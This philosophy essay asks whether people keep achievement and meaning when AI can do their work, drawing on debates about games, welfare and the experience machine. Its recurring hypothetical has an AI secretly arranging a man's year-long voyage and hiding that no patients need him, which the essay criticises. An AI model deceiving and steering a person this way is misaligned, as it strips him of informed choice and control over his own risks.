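Parmer is less convincing about the future, arguing that nobody can automate a practice because automation needs defined steps and a practice keeps redefining them. Recent AI systems can work through research problems without anyone listing the steps, so being open-ended no longer does much to protect work from automation. But a person could still find meaning, for the reasons Parmer gives, in taking part in a practice where machines also do some of the work.

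On the practice view, the research case also has a problem that Bradford's test misses. Parmer thinks a worker takes only a limited part in a practice if others hand her a finished goal and nothing she learns along the way affects what anyone does next. The mathematician could prove one hard lemma after another and still be in this position. She would take a fuller part if the AI changed its choice of problems in response to what she learned, or if she chose some herself.

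### Did it, could have done it, or set it

A machine can affect a person's achievement by doing the job, by being able to do it even though the person does it, or by choosing the job and making it manageable.

If the AI writes a proof and the mathematician signs it, the proof is not her achievement. If the AI supplies the main idea and she fills in the details, the details are her achievement. But if a machine found a proof last year and she works out her own without looking at it, she has still proved the theorem.

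The mathematician Timothy Gowers did something like this as a boy. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Gowers recalls that at about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that two cubes can't add up to a cube, and likewise for all higher powers. He began with cubes, unaware that Euler had proved that case over 200 years earlier. He failed, but as he reconstructs it, he noticed a pattern in the gaps between successive cubes:

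| Starting from | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
|---|---|
| First differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Second differences | 12, 18, 24 |
| Third differences | 6, 6 |

The third differences of cubes are always 6, or 3 × 2 × 1. When he was 11, Gowers found by experiment that the fourth differences of fourth powers are always 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and that higher powers follow the same pattern. Mathematicians had known this for centuries, so his discovery was of no use to them. But it was hard for him at that age and he did it himself, so by Bradford's test he achieved as much as he would have if nobody had known.

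A machine that could have done the job but didn't is even less of a threat to achievement. A climber who ignores a mountain's cable car climbs as much rock as she would if nobody had built it. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, says he knows of no one who gave up the high jump after mechanical flight was invented. Achievement differs here from real influence. The firefighter with a second crew standing by had little influence over whether the house survived, but putting out the fire was her achievement.

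An unused machine can make a difference in two ways. It can beat people in a comparison, which is probably what happened to Lee Sedol, who wanted to be the best player and not just a very good one. It can also make a person's effort arbitrary. If the climber is taking insulin to a stranded hiker, refusing the cable car makes hers a slower rescue, not a greater one. If she set out to climb the mountain, her effort isn't arbitrary, because riding up would not have been climbing. (Many games depend on the same distinction.)

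When the machine sets the task, the person is more like a student doing exercises. A teacher picks a problem that the class can solve with what they have just learned. The student still solves it herself, but the teacher has helped by finding a question worth asking, which in research can be a large part of the achievement, and by letting her know that she can answer it. Researchers often lack this assurance, and can spend years trying to prove something that turns out to be false. If the mathematician knows that the AI predicts she will prove the lemma in about three weeks, she can stop worrying that it is false or too hard for her. Proving it is still her achievement, but a smaller one than if she had found the lemma herself and had no idea whether she would succeed.

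The sailor in the challenge case has not helped any patients, but he can claim the voyage as his achievement if the AI planned it and left him to sail. He can claim less of it if the AI corrected his course while he slept.

### Mathematics in 2026

These questions became practical for mathematicians in 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, after thousands of agents had worked in parallel for 88 hours. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* describes the problem as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

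The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields. They object to companies using those problems as a benchmark, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. According to the text reproduced in Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI*, a solution to a famous problem used to be a clear sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then studied through lectures and discussion. Training in mathematics is meant to teach people to ask new questions as well as answer old ones.

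If understanding is the goal, a machine's proof leaves people with plenty to achieve. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026) quotes Terence Tao's proposal to measure success by "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions". Understanding a long machine proof that well could be very difficult, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the same meeting that people have to do their own understanding. Such understanding is therefore a good candidate for an achievement by Bradford's test.

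Turning understanding into a career is harder. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, wants universities to credit "motivated explanations" as they have credited new proofs. Roughly, these explanations show why anyone would think of the ideas in a proof. This would reward something useful, but AI may also become better than people at explaining. Nobody can understand something for someone else, but a person's understanding does little for others unless she passes it on.

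It is also unclear how much of a proof one person has to understand. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that its standards have always changed. Mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs, and the proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, too many for one person to absorb fully. Nguyen expects groups of people to interpret what AI produces. They could share the achievement of understanding a proof, as a team shares a win, though each member might understand only a small part of it.

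### Credit and careers

Readers of a mathematics paper can't easily tell whether the author or an AI did the difficult part. In his post *Requiem for a Field?*, Peter Woit of Columbia University doubts that mathematics will fare as well as chess, where people still compete even though computers play better. He suggests that mathematics may become more like a chess game in which everyone uses a computer program, whether or not they admit it. A mathematician who works without AI achieves just as much as before, but she may have trouble convincing others that she did the work herself.

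Mathematicians were worried about credit before the medallists wrote. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, came out in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *The world’s mathematicians just issued a formal declaration*, the declaration warns that AI threatens the system of attribution, and it objects to AI companies using published research without consent.

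Authorship rules cannot settle who achieved what. If all the important ideas came from a model, the people named on the paper did not achieve the proof, though they may have done a lot of checking and explaining. If the model used other people's ideas, those people deserve some of the credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University accused OpenAI of copying an unusual approach to Navier–Stokes that he and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had spent months developing. OpenAI denied having had any access to their work.

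AI may also change who stays in mathematics. On the day Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, he announced that he was leaving research mathematics to work for OpenAI. He expects that within a few years people won't be able to compete with AI agents at his kind of problem-solving. Woit doesn't know whether Tsimerman is right, and calls him a very special case, since a medallist has little left to win and OpenAI pays far more than a university. Mathematicians early in their careers may have more to lose. Few people can spend years on difficult mathematics without a salary, so a young mathematician who loses hers may lose the chance at achievements that AI had not made impossible.

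### Lederman on coming second

Proving a theorem and being the first to prove it are different achievements, and AI threatens the second much more directly. Lederman, who teaches at the University of Texas at Austin, grew up thinking of discoveries as the grand prizes of life. In his 2025 essay on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, he compares research to polar exploration. Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911, and Robert Falcon Scott was devastated to find Amundsen's flag there a month later. If machines make all the remaining discoveries, people won't be able to devote their lives to making them.

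Lederman decided that this isn't an irreparable loss, despite being tempted to call it one. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think that Fleming's life had gone any worse. Fleming's work still saved a vast number of people whom the alien's discovery had not helped. Lederman concludes that a discovery matters for what it brings about, such as a cure, understanding or the discoverer's joy.

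The alien example is a good argument against caring only about being first, but it depends on the alien being far away. If the alien had sent penicillin to every hospital on Earth, Fleming's discovery would have saved nobody. AI is more like an alien that shares its discoveries, because it can publish results before people reach them. A person who makes a discovery second still has the joy and the understanding, but may lose the chance to be useful.

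Lederman discusses usefulness separately. He thinks that meeting other people's needs is good in itself and that its disappearance would be a real loss, though love, art and freely chosen projects could outweigh it. He says it would be narcissistic to regret the end of disease because it left you nobody to rescue. That seems right about disease, but it is less clear that it applies to mathematics, where many problems can wait and much of the point of solving them is that people come to understand something.

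He hopes that people will come to value understanding even when a machine made the discovery first, but he doesn't find this much comfort himself. He was trained to produce knowledge, not just acquire it, and he sympathizes with Lee Sedol. He compares his feelings to mourning the dialects of an Italian valley without wanting to return to the poverty in which people's grandparents spoke them. He also fears that a superintelligence's work would be as incomprehensible to people as human work is to a cockroach. People could then no longer fall back on understanding what the machines had discovered, and nobody could pass Tao's test.

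The mathematician in the research case still has something to understand. She can't be sure of being first, since the AI could prove her lemma this afternoon, but she can still prove it herself. Whether that is worth three weeks of her time depends partly on what she would learn from the AI's proof. Gowers learned a lot from a problem he couldn't solve, which suggests that trying teaches people things that reading doesn't, though one childhood memory is not much evidence. If she could learn just as much by reading the AI's proof in a day, finding her own would be harder to defend as a way of understanding mathematics. Her reason would have to be that she wants to prove things, as the climber wants to climb.

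## Tasks designed for the benefit of the person doing them

A climber can have good reasons to walk up a mountain that has a cable car, even if nobody needs her at the top. If people can also have good reasons to do other difficult things that nobody needs done, an AI could find such things for them to do. In the challenge case, the AI designs a year of boat repair and sailing for the man's own sake, and the clinic has plenty of medicine.

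### Shallow and deep redundancy

Hammerton's (2024) review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains Bostrom's distinction between two ways people could become redundant. In one, shallow redundancy, machines do nearly all the jobs. Bostrom thinks a culture of leisure could cope with this by teaching people to enjoy things like art, nature, sport and conversation. As Bayesian Investor's *Book review* notes, he points out that children and retired people already live without jobs and aren't seen as failures.

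In deep redundancy, machines also take over what people do for themselves, as in what Bostrom calls the post-instrumental condition. Tiny robots could keep a woman's muscles fit while she slept, and an AI could edit a new language into her brain. A man who is only shallowly redundant has no employer but may still have to mend an old boat himself if he wants it to float, whereas a deeply redundant man could have it mended for him within hours.

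In the podcast interview *The path to utopia* (Clearer Thinking, 2024), Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. Needs such as paying the rent and brushing one's teeth give a life its shape, and without them people might become contented "pleasure blobs". He thinks pleasure might turn out to be the most important thing in such a world, but he would add rich experiences, such as contemplating beauty, and then something to strive for.

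### Made-up purposes and natural ones

Bostrom uses golf as an example of an artificial purpose. Golfers adopt the goal of getting a ball into a hole even though nobody needs it there, and they make a limit on methods part of the goal. Otherwise they could carry the ball to the hole by hand. If capable machines were common, the limit would also have to rule out asking an AI to do it.

An AI could create a purpose for someone in the same way. For the sailor, it might choose an island he would like to reach and rule out engines, drones and help with the steering. It would look for a boat in bad enough shape to keep him busy for a year, but not so bad that he gave up, and it would then have to leave the work to him.

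Some purposes would remain even if nobody invented any. Suppose the sailor's sister lives on the island and would love him to arrive under sail, as their father used to. If he wants to please her, he has to sail there himself, because a drone delivery can't replace a visit from her brother. The same is true if he has promised her that he will come. Bostrom calls such purposes more real or natural than goals people invent for themselves. He thinks they are common, especially in traditions, since a village would hardly be keeping up its rituals if it built robots to perform them. The podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, adds that a wedding speech written by an AI can disappoint the couple, however good it is. The Independent mentions another of Bostrom's examples, a handmade gift that expresses a feeling.

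Some purposes are hard to classify as artificial or natural. Bostrom suggests that a person could give a friend a purpose by coming to want the friend to do something, though he admits that the bare two-person version is a bit "hokey". If the sailor's sister wants him to come only because he seems to need a project, her wish is real but contrived, and it would be more contrived if an AI had talked her into it. He would still have a reason to go, since she would be disappointed if he didn't, but he might feel differently about the trip if he knew why she had asked. One rough test is whether she would still want him to come if he already had plenty to do.

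Bostrom expects reasons like these to matter more once people have no urgent problems, much as stars become visible when the sun goes down. He may be right, but it is hard to know how many such reasons there would be. An AI can't supply them alone, because they depend on what other people want, and few people would often want something like a visit by sailing boat. Most of a deeply redundant person's projects might have to be artificial.

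### Suits's definition of a game

The philosopher Bernard Suits argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that people in a perfect world would spend their time playing games. The title refers to Aesop's fable, in which a grasshopper plays all summer while an ant works, and Suits took the grasshopper's side. His short definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Thomas Hurka sets out the full version in *Games and the Good*, a pair of papers by Hurka and John Tasioulas. It has three parts:

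| Part | In golf | In the open voyage |
|---|---|---|
| Prelusory goal: a result one can describe without mentioning the game | A ball is in a hole | A box is on the island |
| Constitutive rules: they forbid the most efficient ways of getting that result | No carrying the ball | No engine, drone or help with the steering |
| Lusory attitude: the player accepts the rules because they make the activity possible | The golfer wants to play golf | The sailor wants to sail there |

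The attitude is essential. Hurka's example is a farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine. His method is inefficient, but he isn't playing, because he would use a machine if he could.

The sailor on the secret voyage is like the farmer. If he thinks his boat is the only way to get medicine to the patients, he puts up with the leaks and headwinds because he has to. The AI has designed something with the structure of a game, but he believes it is a job, so arguments for the value of playing games don't automatically apply to him.

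Suits imagined a future in which machines fulfill every wish, so nobody has to do one thing to get another. One of his characters could order houses by telepathy but builds them by carpentry because it takes more skill. John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), calls activities like this "games by default", as opposed to games by design, such as chess. Scientific research would also become a game by default.

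Christopher Yorke objects that nobody can say what games would keep such people happy. Suits stipulates that nobody in his utopia would be harmed or bored. Yorke infers that it would have no boxing, no Diplomacy (a board game in which players lie to each other), no games of pure luck and eventually no chess, since people with endless time would exhaust it. Danaher replies that future medicine could heal injured boxers, and that it doesn't matter if people tire of a game as long as they can move on to another. An AI that designs games would make this easier by producing new ones whenever people wanted them.

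Yorke also doubts that people today could understand a life without needs. Even Suits's utopians have to eat and avoid boredom. Danaher thinks Suits must have meant a world with far fewer practical needs, rather than none. He suspects that people would soon find new needs anyway, such as status. That seems likely, and new needs would make utopia easier to imagine but less pleasant.

### Is difficulty worth having?

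Hurka argues that playing a good game well is valuable even though its goal is trivial, but he doesn't accept that games are the highest good. Like Bradford, he thinks difficulty is a large part of what makes something an achievement. If difficult activities are good because they are difficult, playing a game can be good whatever it produces.

He offers a simple way of scoring complexity, which he calls artificial but illustrative. Every goal that a person achieves, other than by luck, gets one point, plus one for each goal achieved as a means to it. Suppose the sailor's year looks like this:

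- He reaches the island (7 points).
  - To do so, he makes the boat seaworthy (3 points).
    - He repairs the hull (1 point).
    - He mends the sails (1 point).
  - He also learns to sail (3 points).
    - He learns to read charts (1 point).
    - He learns to handle the boat in a strong wind (1 point).

That makes 17 points. Seven unrelated tasks would score only 7.

The same arithmetic can roughly estimate how much an AI's help would diminish his achievement. If the AI secretly repaired the hull, he would lose one point for the hull and one for each of the two goals above it, leaving 14. If it towed him the last few miles, he would lose all 7 points for reaching the island, leaving 10. The exact numbers mean little, but the comparison suggests why help at the very end can spoil an achievement more than help with an early step.

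On the secret voyage he achieves the same seven goals, so he also scores 17. But he thinks he has achieved an eighth, supplying patients who need medicine, which would be worth another 8 points. By Hurka's scoring, deceiving him takes away nothing he had in the open version.

The deception does deprive him of something else that Hurka values. Hurka holds that if something is good, loving it for what makes it good is a further good. A golfer who enjoys golf because it is hard has this further good as well as the achievement. A professional who plays purely for the money lacks it, and so does the sailor if he only wishes the crossing were easier for the patients' sake.

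Hurka admits that games lack the extra value of bringing about something good, so Tiger Woods deserves less admiration than Nelson Mandela, even if golf at that level is as hard as politics. Farming or medicine played as a game in Suits's utopia would also lack this value, because anyone there could produce food or cure a disease by pushing a button. Hurka thinks such a world might still be better on balance than one that needs farmers and doctors.

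Other philosophers who defend games disagree that difficulty is the point. Tasioulas argues that the main good in games is play, not achievement. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Games and the art of agency*, suggests that rules often make things difficult for the sake of the experience, such as the moment when a climber's movement exactly fits the rock. In Twister, the funniest part is when everybody falls over. On this view, an easier game can be better than a harder one. Nguyen notes in *Defending Games* that Suits himself thought games could be valuable in many ways.

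An AI that designs challenges would, at least in practice, have to take a position on this. If Hurka is right, it should give the sailor roughly the hardest voyage he can manage, but if Nguyen is right, a gentle trip along the coast might do him more good.

### Nguyen on shaping the player

Nguyen argues that game designers create obstacles for players and also decide what players will be able to do and what they will want. Reiner Knizia, a well-known board game designer, calls the scoring system his most important resource because it creates the players' motivation. Friends who sit down to a new board game have no interest in green tokens. Once they learn that green tokens win the game, they may work hard to collect them for two hours, then put them away and forget about them. Nguyen calls such goals "disposable ends".

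People can adopt a goal, such as winning a game, for the sake of the struggle to reach it. Nguyen once took up racquetball with his wife for health and fun. During a match he tried hard to win, but he imagines turning down free lessons that only he would get, because they would make the matches lopsided. Someone who cared only about winning would take the lessons.

An AI that designs a year of someone's life has this power on a much larger scale, and the person may find it harder to set aside the goals it gives them. According to Nguyen, the power is tolerable in ordinary games because players keep a wider self in the background. They remember that they are playing a game, check now and then whether it is still fun, and stop if the fire alarm goes off. A host who starts a game of charades to help shy guests mingle will drop it if they begin to bicker, and winning will immediately seem pointless.

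In the open version, the sailor can make the same check. By March he may be sick of sanding and decide the project was a mistake. In the secret version he can't, because he doesn't know it's a game. If he is exhausted and frightened halfway across, he may press on because he thinks people will suffer if he turns back. A design meant to benefit him could put him in more danger than an open one, and the AI would have to watch him more closely to make up for it.

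### Danaher's case for a life of games

*In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) argues that people should welcome the end of work and withdraw into a life made up largely of games, friends and family. Danaher adds triviality to Suits's definition of a game, meaning that a game serves no higher purpose and its players know it. The skills, friendships and frustrations in a game can still be real.

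Danaher offers three arguments for a life of games. The best is that people such as master carpenters and chess players flourish by devoting themselves to doing something well. The need to make money often gets in the way, for example by pushing a carpenter into mass production, and in a world of games they could concentrate on the craft. The second argument draws on Hannah Arendt, who ranked creative action among other people above the endless labour of staying alive. Danaher admits that this will persuade only readers who share her ranking. The third defends idleness, on the grounds that people who don't need a job are harder to manipulate and freer to live as they choose.

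That defence addresses people's dependence on employers, but it is much less reassuring if the AI that picks the games also supplies the food, since people would then depend on the AI instead. Danaher declines to say which games people should play because he thinks this would undermine their freedom, so he seems aware that choosing matters. His argument better supports giving the sailor time and a boatyard than giving him a voyage.

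Critics may say that people would live impoverished lives if machines developed all the cures and made all the discoveries. Danaher replies that lives can be good in different ways that are hard to rank, and that people might have a duty to step aside. For example, if self-driving cars were much safer than human drivers, it would be wrong to insist on driving. This explains why people should let machines do important work, but people could still lose something by doing so.

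### If the player knows that nothing depends on it

Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther think that games can make people's lives go well without making them meaningful. In *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work*, they argue that a meaningful activity aims at something of real value, such as helping people, finding the truth or creating beauty. Players who know that their game is trivial can't rationally aim at any of these by playing it. Automation would therefore leave a "striving gap" as well as a lack of achievements, and Danaher's games would not fill that gap.

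Knell and Rüther illustrate this with a version of the Sisyphus myth in which the gods arrange for his boulder to roll down a million times and then stay at the top. They say his task now fits Danaher's definition of a game, yet it seems as meaningless as ever.

The example of Sisyphus doesn't show that restoring and sailing a boat would be meaningless. The gods condemned him to push the boulder, so he hasn't accepted the rules voluntarily and isn't playing a game. If he had volunteered, he would be playing a game, but an extremely dull one, and Hurka allows that achievements made up of the same step over and over may have little value. The example therefore shows only that a game can be meaningless.

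Knell and Rüther's general point, that a meaningful aim must be realistic from the point of view of the person acting, still holds. The sailor can rationally aim to help patients on the secret voyage, because he has no idea that they don't need him, but he can't on the open voyage. A designer who worried only about the striving gap would therefore have a reason to lie to him. Knell and Rüther don't suggest this. They also think meaning requires activities to produce something valuable, so the lie would meet only part of their requirements.

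They would rather give everyone a small part-time job in care or teaching, and count understanding art and science as meaningful in itself. They make the large assumption that machines without consciousness or empathy can't adequately replace people in caring work, but their proposal may not need it. If a patient would rather have a human visitor, the visitor has a natural purpose in Bostrom's sense even if a machine could do everything else better.

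The philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning in life creates a similar problem for Bostrom. As Hammerton summarizes it, a meaningful life must be oriented toward the good in a way that produces value. If machines can produce everything at least as well as people can, nobody meets this condition. Bostrom replies that people could still be virtuous and love and appreciate the good around them, and asks why that isn't enough. He develops his own theory, in which a meaningful life doesn't have to produce anything good.

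Hammerton finds this exploration effective but incomplete. Bostrom shows that at least one plausible theory allows for meaning in utopia, but he doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals. He also suggests that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for a lack of meaning, but he doesn't say how to weigh them against meaning, so it is hard to tell whether the trade would be worth it. Bayesian Investor objects that Bostrom barely considers whether people could be happy without purpose, though he mentions that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to it.

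The example of the sailor's sister answers Metz better than Bostrom's reply does. If she is happier because her brother came himself, he has produced something valuable that no machine could have produced in his place. Human effort would then not be completely redundant, even if machines did everything else. This answer applies only to voyages that somebody wants him to make.

### When the designer can always step in

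A challenge can be real even if its designer can rescue the player at any moment, just as climbers who use ropes still climb. Whether it is real depends on how the rescue affects the attempt.

Nguyen tells a story about a friend's ten-year-old son who was beating his father at Monopoly. The boy was enjoying it so much that whenever his father was about to lose, he gave him enough money to keep playing, so that he could bankrupt him again. Because the father couldn't lose, the game was no longer much of a contest.

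A helicopter that lifts an exhausted climber off a mountain saves her life and ends the climb. Putting her down a little higher, so that she can carry on, is more like the case of the boy with his banknotes. An AI could therefore guarantee the sailor's life without spoiling the voyage, provided that calling for rescue counts as not having completed it. Settling this before he leaves would help, since he can plan around a fixed rule more easily than around help that the AI adjusts during the voyage.

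Some people want to be truly on their own, and guaranteed rescue does spoil the experience for them. The sailor could ask the AI not to rescue him, but an AI designed to look after him might do it anyway. If he suspected that, he would be right to feel that he had never been alone at sea.

### Who decides how hard it should be

An AI that works out how much difficulty is good for someone has already made one of the more important decisions about the challenge. People normally make that decision themselves, as Nguyen does when he imagines refusing the racquetball lessons.

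People also happily give others control over their tasks. Chess tutors choose moves that a pupil can learn from, and parents make moves that keep a game fun for a child. Adults pay coaches to push them harder than they would push themselves. In these cases the person, or a child's parent, can usually see what is happening and change it. A runner who finds the training plan too hard can tell the coach or find another one.

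The worry is therefore most serious if the sailor doesn't know that anyone is setting the difficulty, or can't change it. The worry also grows as the AI gets better at choosing the difficulty. If every task is exactly hard enough, he never has to ask himself what he can manage, and he may lose the ability to judge that. The AI also has to decide what makes a challenge good, and philosophers disagree about whether that is achievement, play or experience. If the AI never asks the sailor, it chooses the purpose of his year for him.

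### Four ways to the same island

Suppose that the same man restores the same boat and sails to the same island, but the idea comes about in different ways. He might see the boat in a yard and decide to do it. He might ask an AI for something hard that would take a year. The AI might suggest the voyage when he hadn't asked, and he might like the idea. Or it might arrange for him to come across the boat and to believe that patients are waiting. The main arguments apply to the four versions like this:

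| | Self-chosen | Requested | Proposed | Secretly arranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is he playing a game, by Suits's definition? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, he thinks he has a job |
| Does he get Hurka's value of difficulty? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can he love the difficulty for itself? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Does he know that nobody needs the result? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does he produce value, as Metz requires? | No, unless someone wants him to come | Same | Same | Same |
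| Can he agree terms for a rescue? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who sets the difficulty? | He does | The AI, because he asked | The AI, unless he changes it | The AI, without his knowledge |

The objections from Metz and from Knell and Rüther apply equally to the voyage he thought of himself and the one an AI suggested, because they are objections to doing things that nobody needs. Someone who thinks the self-chosen voyage is a fine way to spend a year therefore can't use them against the one the AI suggested.

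A proposal can be better than his own idea. If he has never been near a boat, a friend who suggests sailing would be doing him a favour. But a proposal leaves him less to decide than a request does, since he hasn't said he wants a challenge at all. One suggestion does little harm, but twenty years of them might leave him less able to form his own aims, as Schwartz feared routine jobs do. An AI could reduce this risk by offering several quite different ideas, or by waiting until he asks.

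The one apparent advantage of the secret arrangement is that he believes he is needed. (Whether that belief makes his life better, if he never learns the truth, is a question about welfare.) But he loses the chance to treat the voyage as a game and to quit it as one, and he has no say in how dangerous it gets. If being needed is what he is missing, it would be better to look for someone who really wants him to come.

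The designer can still keep some details from the person. A treasure hunt would be no fun if the host gave away the answers at the start, but the guests do know that someone hid the clues. Likewise, the AI could let the sailor discover that the island's harbour is tricky to enter at low tide.

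## Whether losing influence is bad in itself

Losing influence can harm people through its effects. A clerk whom nobody needs has less bargaining power, and a sailor whose AI secretly fixed his mistakes may drown in his next boat. But someone could worry about all this and still think that influence is only useful, like an umbrella. It is a stronger claim that losing influence makes a person's life worse even if nothing bad comes of it and she never notices. (How far the effects damage people's health is a separate question, which studies of real workers help to answer.)

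### Three sailors

The stronger claim is easiest to test on people whose experiences are exactly alike. Suppose that Adam, Ben and Carl each restore a boat and sail to an island clinic with a box of medicine. They feel the same fear in the same storms, get the same welcome, and die old and happy without learning anything more about the voyage. Only the facts behind it differ:

- Adam's patients have no medicine, and nobody else can bring them any.
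- Ben's patients have no medicine either, but an AI has a loaded drone ready in case he fails.
- Carl's clinic already has plenty, and an AI has hidden this from him, as in the secret version of the challenge case.

Adam influences whether the patients get their medicine. Ben brings medicine they use, but they would have got it without him. Carl brings them nothing they need.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of welfare into three families, one of which is hedonism. Hedonists hold that a person's welfare consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. Adam, Ben and Carl had the same pleasures and pains, so a hedonist has to conclude that their lives went equally well.

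Desire theorists hold that people do well to the extent that they get what they want. They must really get it, and not just believe that they have. The answer then depends on what exactly the sailors wanted:

| He wants | Adam gets it | Ben gets it | Carl gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| To feel useful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The patients to have medicine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| To bring the patients medicine they need | Yes | Yes | No |
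| The patients' treatment to depend on him | Yes | No | No |

The last desire is peculiar. If Ben had it and learned about the drone, he would have to be sorry that his patients had been safe all along. Wanting influence over one's own life is less peculiar, because a woman who wants to earn her own living can get what she wants without anyone else being in danger. On a desire theory, she loses something if an AI secretly tops up her income to a fixed sum.

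Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people for reasons other than pleasure or getting what they want. Carl is worse off than Adam on most such lists, because he is wrong about the main fact of his year and never achieved what he set out to do. Ben is wrong only about a drone, so he is seriously worse off than Adam only if influence itself belongs on the list. It is hard to believe that a drone he never saw made his life go worse.

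It would be more troubling if an AI backed up everything Ben ever did with something like the drone, so that his career, marriage and children turned out the same whatever he chose. Some list theorists count autonomy as a good, and a man whose choices never changed anything would hardly be governing his own life. So influence may matter much more over a whole life than over any one outcome.

Some philosophers combine the theories and say that the goods on a list benefit only people who want or enjoy them. On this hybrid view, if a clerk doesn't care whether her work makes a difference, losing that influence harms her only through its effects.

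### The experience machine

Hedonists give the simplest answer about the sailors, so it matters whether hedonism is true. The most famous argument against it is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974. A person floats in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate her brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. She chooses the experiences beforehand, then forgets choosing them. Nozick expected most people to refuse to enter the machine, even though life in it would be more pleasant than their own.

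Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, set out part of the argument as premises. With the last steps added from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, it runs roughly like this:

1. When told to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality to the machine.
2. The best explanation is that reality matters to them in itself.
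3. The best explanation of *that* is that reality really is good for people in itself.
4. So pleasure is not the only thing that is good for people, and hedonism is false.

The third step can't be a strict deduction. Most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that a contented hermit is making a mistake.

Even if the argument works, it doesn't show that losing influence in particular is bad. A person in the tank has no effect on the world outside, but she also has no real friends, believes many false things and never does what she seems to be doing.

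### What people choose

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put Nozick's question to 79 students, and 66 preferred reality. But they may have had other reasons for refusing the machine. About a third of them ignored the terms of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. They might also have preferred whatever life they already had, a tendency known as status quo bias.

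Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the question. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked students to imagine a stranger telling them that their lives so far had been a simulation and offering to unplug them. The stranger told some students nothing about their real lives, others that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and others that they were prisoners in a maximum-security jail.

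Weijers instead asked about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He now has to choose one for good, and he won't remember choosing. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, again asked people about themselves, and told some of them that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own.

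| Survey | Question | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 79 students | Enter Nozick's machine? | 84% |
| De Brigard, 24 students | Leave the machine for an unknown life? | 54% |
| De Brigard, 24 students | Leave it for Monaco? | 50% |
| De Brigard, 24 students | Leave it for prison? | 13% |
| Weijers, about 80 students | Boris, much happier in the machine | 45% |
| Cosker-Rowland, 81 online workers | Boris, equally happy either way | 90% |
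| Weijers, 140 online workers | Enter a machine yourself? | 58% |
| Weijers, 101 online workers | The same, with family and friends in theirs | 32% |

If people refused Nozick's machine purely because they value reality, a similar majority should want to leave it, but only about half of De Brigard's students did. De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they know, real or not. But his groups were tiny, and the 13% who chose to leave the machine for prison were three people. The prison result is also poor evidence of status quo bias because people have an excellent reason to avoid prison, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it as evidence of that bias.

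Weijers's results give a better idea of how much status quo bias matters. Support for the machine was about 40 percentage points higher in the story of Boris than in Nozick's question. Weijers attributes 16 of these points to removing irrelevant factors from the story, 12 to asking about a stranger, and 12 to making the stranger's life already half simulated. Status quo bias therefore explains between 12 and 24 points, or 30% to 60% of the difference, depending on whether people are also less attached to a stranger's present life than to their own.

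People's relationships seem to matter about as much. Support for reality fell by 26 points when everyone's family and friends had already left it, even though entering a machine wouldn't reunite anyone. Apparently, many people who say they want reality mainly value the people in it.

Comparing two versions of the Boris story comes closer to testing influence. In the earlier version, machine users really made autonomous decisions, while in the later one they only felt as if they did. About 60% of students chose the machine for Boris in the earlier version and 55% in the later one. The two versions went to different groups of students, and a gap that small could easily be chance. Even if the gap is real, it suggests that making real decisions matters little to most people once they have accepted a simulated world.

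### What is left of the argument

Cosker-Rowland's survey is the best evidence that people still care about reality when choosing it requires no sacrifice. Its main weakness is that respondents had no option to say the two lives were equally good, as a hedonist would want to. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this severely undermines the study. That seems too harsh, since people also had to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference.

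The "freebie problem" is more serious. Nobody can be certain that hedonism is true, so even a fairly convinced hedonist should choose reality if it would make them no less happy. The survey therefore shows that people think reality may be worth something, but not how much.

Moral feelings could also affect the answers. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer point out that a real life can do some good in the world and a simulated one can't, so people may prefer the real one because it is more admirable, not because it is better for the person living it. The same problem arises when comparing Adam with Carl, but not with Ben, who helps his patients as much as Adam does. Ben's case is therefore a better test of whether losing influence is bad in itself, and the missing influence seems to matter least there.

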